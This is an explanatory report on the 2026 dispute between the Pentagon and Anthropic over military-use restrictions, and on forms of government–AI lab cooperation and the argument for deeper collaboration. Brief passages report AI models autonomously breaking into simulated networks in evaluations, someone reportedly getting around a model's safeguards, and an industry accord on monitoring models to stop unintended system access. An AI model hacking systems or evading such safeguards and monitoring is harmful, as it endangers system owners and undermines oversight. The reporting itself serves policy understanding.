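# Government and AI lab collaboration on national security, and how to de-escalate disputes between them

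## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A handful of private companies, usually called AI labs or frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so governments that want these models for defence and intelligence have to get them from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. One of their customers is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration calls the Department of War. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether Anthropic could rule out certain military uses of its Claude models. Between 24 February and 4 March, the Secretary of Defense threatened the company with penalties, the President told every federal agency to stop using its products, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

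All three organisations have money and reputation at stake, so their accounts need checking against the court record. The fullest record of the early events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, and her comments on the evidence reflect that, but the dates, emails and letters she listed are mostly undisputed.

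### Claude on classified networks

Much of the dispute is about what happens to a model after the Pentagon receives it. In a classified deployment, a model runs on government networks that hold secret information, and the company may see little of how it is used. Anthropic sees almost nothing after it hands its model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To update the model, Anthropic has to supply a whole new one, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

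Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs automatic monitoring that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the only monitoring is a tool that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore has no technical way to enforce its red lines (uses its terms forbid even where the law would allow them) on a classified network, and depends on the Pentagon to honor the contract.

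US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department.

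Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks. OpenAI held back because it did not feel its safeguards were ready for a classified deployment, as it explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). So at the start of 2026 the Pentagon nominally had four suppliers, but it relied most for classified work on Anthropic, which was about to refuse its terms.

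The Pentagon had not previously objected to Anthropic's usage terms. Its version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of force without a human in control. Both prohibitions were in place when Anthropic obtained its clearance and its $200 million agreement.

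### From "any lawful use" to the deadline

On the undisputed facts, the dispute began in the autumn of 2025, though newspaper accounts often date it to January 2026. The two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December until 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

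Amodei's stated reasons included that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. He also offered more than once to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Michael described the talks differently. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a 4 December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

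On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every lab. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that promised an end to "utopian idealism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Michael could no longer make an exception for Anthropic without departing from Hegseth's order.

The same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Press reports later linked Claude to the operation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays Al Jazeera's account, which does not detail what the model did. As part of the government's case against Anthropic, Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors.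 The administrative record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

Both sides were by then arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he repeated the argument to the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides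 meant what they said, they disagreed less about the uses Anthropic feared than about whether a supplier's contract should forbid them.

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. Her account of the meeting is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that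 Claude is a hazard and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon had asked for.

### The break

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

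The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, withdrew Anthropic's models from its AI platform. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. That same Friday night, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified deployment, and published an account of the terms on 28 February. The United States went to war with Iran within hours of the deal.

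Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, after the announcements. His letter, which Anthropic received the next day, cited Section 3252, a defence procurement law. He made a parallel determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The appeals judges who considered the FASCSA determination attributed it to a refusal by Anthropic, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael had supplied the reasoning in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

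### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the night the government shut out Anthropic, its closest rival, so it had good reason to explain itself. Most of its statement defends the contract and its safeguards, but three of the claims concern how governments and AI labs should deal with each other in general.

OpenAI's first claim is that a good future will require "real and deep collaboration between the government and the AI labs". OpenAI did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means lasting cooperation that goes beyond selling a product, such as joint testing, shared information about threats and help with security. In the same statement, OpenAI also spoke of collaboration between AI efforts and "the democratic process". That is different from collaborating with the Pentagon, which is only one executive department. A lab that lobbied Congress for limits the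 Pentagon opposed would be taking part in the democratic process but not collaborating well with the Pentagon.

OpenAI said it had asked that "the same terms be made available to all AI labs", but did not report the Pentagon's answer. On 2 March, when it announced additional language on domestic surveillance, it said only that it hoped the changes would help create a pathway for other labs. Whether Anthropic could have accepted those terms is disputed. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published.

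OpenAI called the dispute "a very bad way to kick off this next phase of collaboration". It said that it had signed its own agreement partly to de-escalate tensions between the Pentagon and the labs, that it had asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic, and that it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Its conduct can be read less kindly, because the agreement it signed that night gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude when the lack of one was Anthropic's strongest bargaining advantage.

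The sections below examine these claims. They cover what collaboration consists of, whether the case for it holds, who should decide on military uses, whether common terms would help, what harm the dispute has done, and how to de-escalate such disputes.

### From March to December 2026

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law the Pentagon had relied on. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did former secretaries of the armed services and several technology trade associations. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the President, filed one supporting the Pentagon.

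In August Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and the wider ban as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but on 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The second ruling matters more for companies that use Claude in defence work because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

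While it fought Anthropic in court, the government kept working with the company on other things. In April Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss it, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. The Pentagon also still depended on Claude for a time. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost that draws on CNBC's reporting, reports that the military was using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief was saying that about 90 per cent of classified AI work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow that month, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

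As of early December 2026, the FASCSA designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had appeared in the news by 4 December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither side has announced settlement talks over the designation. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Relations with the White House look warmer.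 On 3 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX met the President's AI task force to set dates for the internal controls and outside audits the companies had agreed to under the administration's AI accord (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

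## Forms of cooperation between governments and AI labs

While the Pentagon was shutting Anthropic out, other parts of the US government were buying and testing its models and asking for its newest one. These are all forms of cooperation, which differ in what each side gives the other and in who controls the model, meaning who decides whether to release it, who may use it and for what. An arrangement counts as cooperation only if both sides are free to refuse it; otherwise it is an order. This section covers eight forms, ranging from an arm's-length purchase to state ownership.

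| Form | The lab gives | The government gives | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a service | Access to a model | Payment | The lab sets the terms; the agency chooses tasks within them |
| Testing before release | Early access, often with safeguards removed | Expert evaluation | The lab |
| Sharing threat information | Reports of attacks and flaws | Intelligence about attackers | The lab |
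| Protecting model weights | Access to its sites, staff and systems | Secure facilities, counterintelligence, money | The lab, under government security rules |
| Joint research | Models and engineers | Laboratories, data and scientific problems | Shared, project by project |
| Voluntary accord | Public promises | Restraint in regulating | The lab |
| Compulsion | Whatever the order requires | Nothing | The government |
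| State ownership | Shares, or the whole company | Capital | The government, in proportion to its stake |

The table is ordered roughly by how much the government is involved in a lab's own decisions. A voluntary accord comes late because it concerns how companies run themselves, though it gives the government no power over them. The deep collaboration that OpenAI called for fits best in the middle, between a plain purchase and a government order.

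### Buying and testing

The General Services Administration's agreement with Anthropic of 27 October 2026 is a simple purchasing deal. Government buyers get 40 per cent off Claude, pay for what they use and have no minimum spend, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The terms cover all three branches of the federal government and state, local and tribal bodies. OpenAI offers a similar discount of 50 per cent for 27 months. Anthropic's agreement also includes authorised environments for sensitive but unclassified work, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports, but it does not change the Pentagon's designation of the company.

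A lab takes a bigger risk when it lets officials test a model before its public release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

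NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers give CAISI models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed because refusals would hide some of what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Testing can take place in classified environments and continue after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Any resulting improvements are voluntary, so the lab still decides whether to release a model.

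CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Microsoft signed testing agreements with both on the same day, and the newsletter Superintelligence reported that the British agreement was deliberately broader in scope. The institute's work shows why a lab might want outside testers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress on the dispute, notes that the institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

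In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. He encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to these models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period leaves evaluators less time to find problems.

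### Threat information, model weights and research

The same order contains the clearest current example of sharing threat information. It directs the Treasury to work with other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and decides which patches to distribute first, according to the consultancy EY. Setting priorities has become necessary because AI finds so many flaws. Some of the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

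A clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software does little about attacks on the labs themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) argues that competing labs lack reliable channels for sharing news of AI-specific incidents, so a failure at one company can recur at another. It proposes a dedicated sharing centre like those in finance, energy and healthcare, with rules on who can see the information and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of the leading companies, but the paper finds its participation too limited and its security work too shallow.

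Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with 14 participants from industry, government and civil society. It deserves somewhat less weight because several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and governments and would gain if they adopted the recommendations. The authors disclose this, and RAND, the research institute where several of the others work, had independent reviewers check for bias.

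Anyone who copies a model's weights, the files that hold the trained model, can run it without its maker's permission. RAND grades a lab's defences by the strength of attacker they can stop. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private money could get a lab to Security Level 3, which stops moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and to Level 4, which stops highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years. They expect Level 5, which stops a state that spends billions of dollars on the attack, to take at least five years and to require facilities cut off from outside networks, counterintelligence support and other help that only a government can give.

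They describe five kinds of partnership that could close the gap:

- In an infrastructure partnership, a lab uses secure computing sites, possibly built to military specifications.
- In a knowledge-sharing partnership, government hackers attack the lab's defences with methods that private testers cannot easily copy.
- R&D partnerships pay for long-term security research that companies tend to neglect.
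- Regulatory partnerships set security standards that are strict enough to matter and technically feasible.
- Financial partnerships offset the cost with grants or subsidies.

These forms of cooperation differ considerably in how much control the lab gives up. A subsidy leaves the lab in charge of its own buildings, whereas a lab that trained its models at a government site would depend on the government for access. No lab appears to have announced a partnership that would take it to Level 5. The nearest example is a RAND task force in which labs, government security experts and academics are working out what Level 5 should require. The task force produces specifications and does not yet protect any lab's model weights.

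Joint research has gone further, at least in science. President Trump's Genesis Mission order directed the Department of Energy and several science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that officials held their first formal meeting on the order with 24 technology companies on 18 December 2025. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all sent representatives, although Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon about its red lines two weeks earlier. The meeting was about coordination, and each company's contributions still depended on later projects.

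### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not imply that the companies have built AI smarter than people.

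The one-page accord sets out four layers of control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor then assesses the arrangement. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

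The companies signed the accord voluntarily, and it appears to have no legal force. Its only reference to legislation is a line that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The auditors report to the company's own board, so the government might not find out if a company falls short. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, but El Cronista found nothing that gives it a role in enforcing the accord. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the four officials who lead the force.

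The administration chose this design deliberately. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Trump called the approach "self-policing". President Biden also relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. The new accord goes further by naming an outside auditor and a board committee, and a company that had publicly promised both would find it awkward to have neither. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

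### Compulsion and state ownership

The accord came three months after the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, a comparable model with added safeguards, to the public. It described the Mythos 5 release as a collaboration with the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched them off for all customers.

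Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the controls. Anthropic said that officials had not identified specific concerns, but that it understood they believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had been involved, and Fortune (2026) traced the decision to a warning from Amazon. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that the government restored access for selected organisations towards the end of June. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could not refuse the controls and received nothing in return, so they were compulsion even if the security concern was sound. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, imposed them ten days after Trump ordered a voluntary testing framework.

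State ownership of AI labs is still only an idea. PureSource News, a minor outlet, reports that Trump has expressed interest in discussing government equity stakes in major AI companies, but it gives no terms. A small stake might give the government a share of the profits and a few votes, whereas a majority stake would let it choose the managers and settle any dispute over military use by instructing them.

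### Trust, clearance and quarrels

Compulsion requires no trust between a government and a lab. Of the other forms of cooperation, buying requires the least, provided the lab can see how the government uses its product. Anthropic could not do this on classified networks. Testing requires trust on both sides, because the lab hands over a model without its safeguards and the evaluators have to believe that it resembles the one the public will get. Threat sharing requires even more trust. Gekker and colleagues say that companies must be confident that what they report will not bring them disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive harm. Protecting weights probably requires the most, since government staff would learn exactly where a lab's security is weakest. An accord without penalties depends entirely on trust.

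Fewer of the forms require security clearances. An agency can buy Claude for unclassified work, and a company can sign an accord, without any employee holding a clearance. Classified contracts and classified threat intelligence require clearances, and in practice much of the work on Level 5 security would too. The investigation for a full clearance is intrusive. It covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and may include a polygraph test. Gekker and colleagues suggest that some staff could instead go through selected parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without getting a formal clearance. They also admit that strict rules can slow research and put off talented people.

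How well one form of cooperation survives a dispute over another seems to depend on who runs it. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic after the Pentagon had excluded the company, and Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic to its platform for civilian purchases, but only after Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban on 26 March. Cooperation on protecting model weights looks the most fragile. It requires steady commitment for at least five years, and Gekker and colleagues warn that partnerships without clear lines of authority can become politically vulnerable.

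### Mythos as a test of the definition

The government's dealings with Anthropic over its Mythos model do not fit neatly into any one of these forms. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026, it gave a preview to between 40 and 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. One of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, which had excluded the company, according to a source quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but later accounts support it.

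The NSA seems to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos model in more than one way. Its red teams, which break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had access through Project Glasswing, according to an official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Their work probably explains Senator Mark Warner's remark that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which the official said was a misunderstanding of a red-team exercise. The New York Times also reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had personally approved a continuing supply of Anthropic's models to the agency. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays that report, intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos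 also ran on older chips.

The work may have gone well beyond defence. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use and adapt Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

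Other agencies had a harder time getting and using Mythos. The White House was discussing wider federal use by mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Yet in June agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. British intelligence agencies had a more settled route to access through the AI Security Institute. The United States got a comparable one only around the start of December, when Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud to public-sector security teams that pass its verification programme.

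The June export controls then cut off the NSA's red teams from Mythos 5, and some analysts learned that they would lose it too. The agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements.

The NSA's use of Mythos was a form of cooperation, because Anthropic supplied a restricted model and, if the Financial Times is right, its own engineers, and either side could have declined. Embedding engineers also goes beyond an ordinary purchase. But it was not a lasting collaboration, because it had no published terms, relied at least partly on one official's approval, and partly collapsed when another department issued an order. CAISI's testing is closer to a lasting collaboration because it has a standing agreement and a defined purpose.

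Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" from the supply chain dispute, according to Claw Times, a little-known site that cites a CNBC interview. The distinction was convenient for the Pentagon, but it had some merit because Anthropic's terms for government customers already allowed offensive cyber operations. The NSA could therefore use Mythos without either side conceding on surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons.

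## The argument for deep collaboration on national security

OpenAI said that a good future needs deep collaboration between the government and the labs, but it gave its reasons in only a few sentences. The full argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI changes military, cyber and intelligence power.
2. Governments cannot build it alone in time.
3. Labs cannot judge or contain some of its dangers without the state's knowledge and protection.
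4. Decisions about the use of force belong to accountable governments.
5. Buying at arm's length does not meet these needs.

Someone could accept the first four and still think a government should simply buy the models it needs and regulate the companies that make them, so the case for deeper collaboration depends on the fifth.

### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most ambitious version of this argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his longer online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect outright nationalisation,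 and suggested the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, through contracts or a joint venture.

Aschenbrenner thought a start-up could not keep out foreign spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thought commercial competition would push labs to neglect safety. He called his main claim a prediction rather than a recommendation, and admitted he was not confident a government project would be competent. But he wrote that the country would need the government "regardless of the Administration".

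By May 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). As of December 2026 no such project exists, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push the government into taking charge. An attack of roughly that kind happened in July 2026, but the government's main agreement with the labs since then has been the voluntary White House Accord.

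Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and get limited access in return. He ranked this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best score and 3 as the worst:

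| Property | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and he offers them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Feasibility is his proposal's worst score, and the proposal looks even less feasible since the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, which also shut out citizens of allied countries.

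Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a shorter case on X the day after his company signed with the Pentagon. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* collects his answers. He said the AI industry tells the Pentagon that its technology will decide geopolitical conflicts and that China is rushing ahead, then refuses to help, and that he would not react well to that either. He also thought a good relationship between the government and the labs would be critical over the next couple of years. OpenAI added in its own statement that potential adversaries are increasingly building AI into their systems. These reasons bear mainly on the first and fourth premises.

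OpenAI had a commercial interest in the argument. It put the contract's value at a few million dollars, compared with annual revenue of more than $20 billion, but a foothold on classified networks could be worth far more than that first contract.

### Premise 1: AI changes national power

The best public evidence for this premise comes from cyber tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises and simulated attacks on company networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises in April 2026. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated network in 3 out of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

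AISI also tracks how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are least certain for the best models, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

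On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder test that simulates a research company's network, with strong defences and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Almost any attacker could afford that if they could get the model without its safeguards.

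AISI had switched those safeguards off for the test and disabled a Windows feature that protects passwords. No human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

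There is much less public evidence about AI's effect on military and intelligence power. Press reports that the US military used Claude in Venezuela and Iran suggest that commanders find AI useful, but they do not show that it changed the outcome of either operation.

Some critics worry less about whether AI will be decisive than about governments believing it will, because each may then race to get ahead and cut corners on safety. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that security threats are partly constructed by how people talk about them, and that Aschenbrenner's story puts national security far ahead of humanity's shared interest in surviving. It also says that he failed to consider a pause properly. Belfield, who favours a partnership, accepts part of this worry. He argues that secrecy helped cause Cold War panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile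 gap", which encouraged arms racing.

A writer in Lawfare disputed the urgency, arguing that if AGI is a decade away, governments have that long to work on safety and build trust, and need not take desperate steps to win a race by 2027. The cyber results weaken this objection, because governments already have to defend themselves against capable models, regardless of when AGI arrives.

Aschenbrenner and Belfield both reply that a country with a clear lead has time to slow down and work on safety. But the American lead may be too short for that. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to five months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned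 that open models may not match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. The first premise therefore supports cooperation on cyber defence more strongly than it supports a project whose main purpose is to stay ahead.

### Premise 2: Governments cannot build it alone in time

Belfield supports this premise by pointing to high costs and scarce resources. A few companies hold nearly all the necessary chips, talent and data. He estimated in 2024 that training a frontier model cost between $10 million and $100 million, and that if past trends continued, the cost would reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The computing cluster usually costs about ten times as much as the training run. Buying the companies would cost trillions, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

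When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026, it turned to another supplier rather than try to build its own model, and even that switch took months. Government testing also struggles to keep up with new models. The UK's AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

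A government may still be able to build a frontier model. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can develop a decisive technology quickly, but by Aschenbrenner's own account it began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed that official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. A government starting from scratch today would also be competing with companies already years ahead of it.

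The less a government can do for itself, the more its suppliers can shape its decisions. By Altman's account, for example, AI companies warn Pentagon officials that the department is falling behind, and the same companies sell the technology it would use to catch up. In March OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned a working group of lab leaders, cloud providers and Pentagon officials to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. These companies know more about the subject than almost anyone, but they also stand to gain the most from what the department decides.

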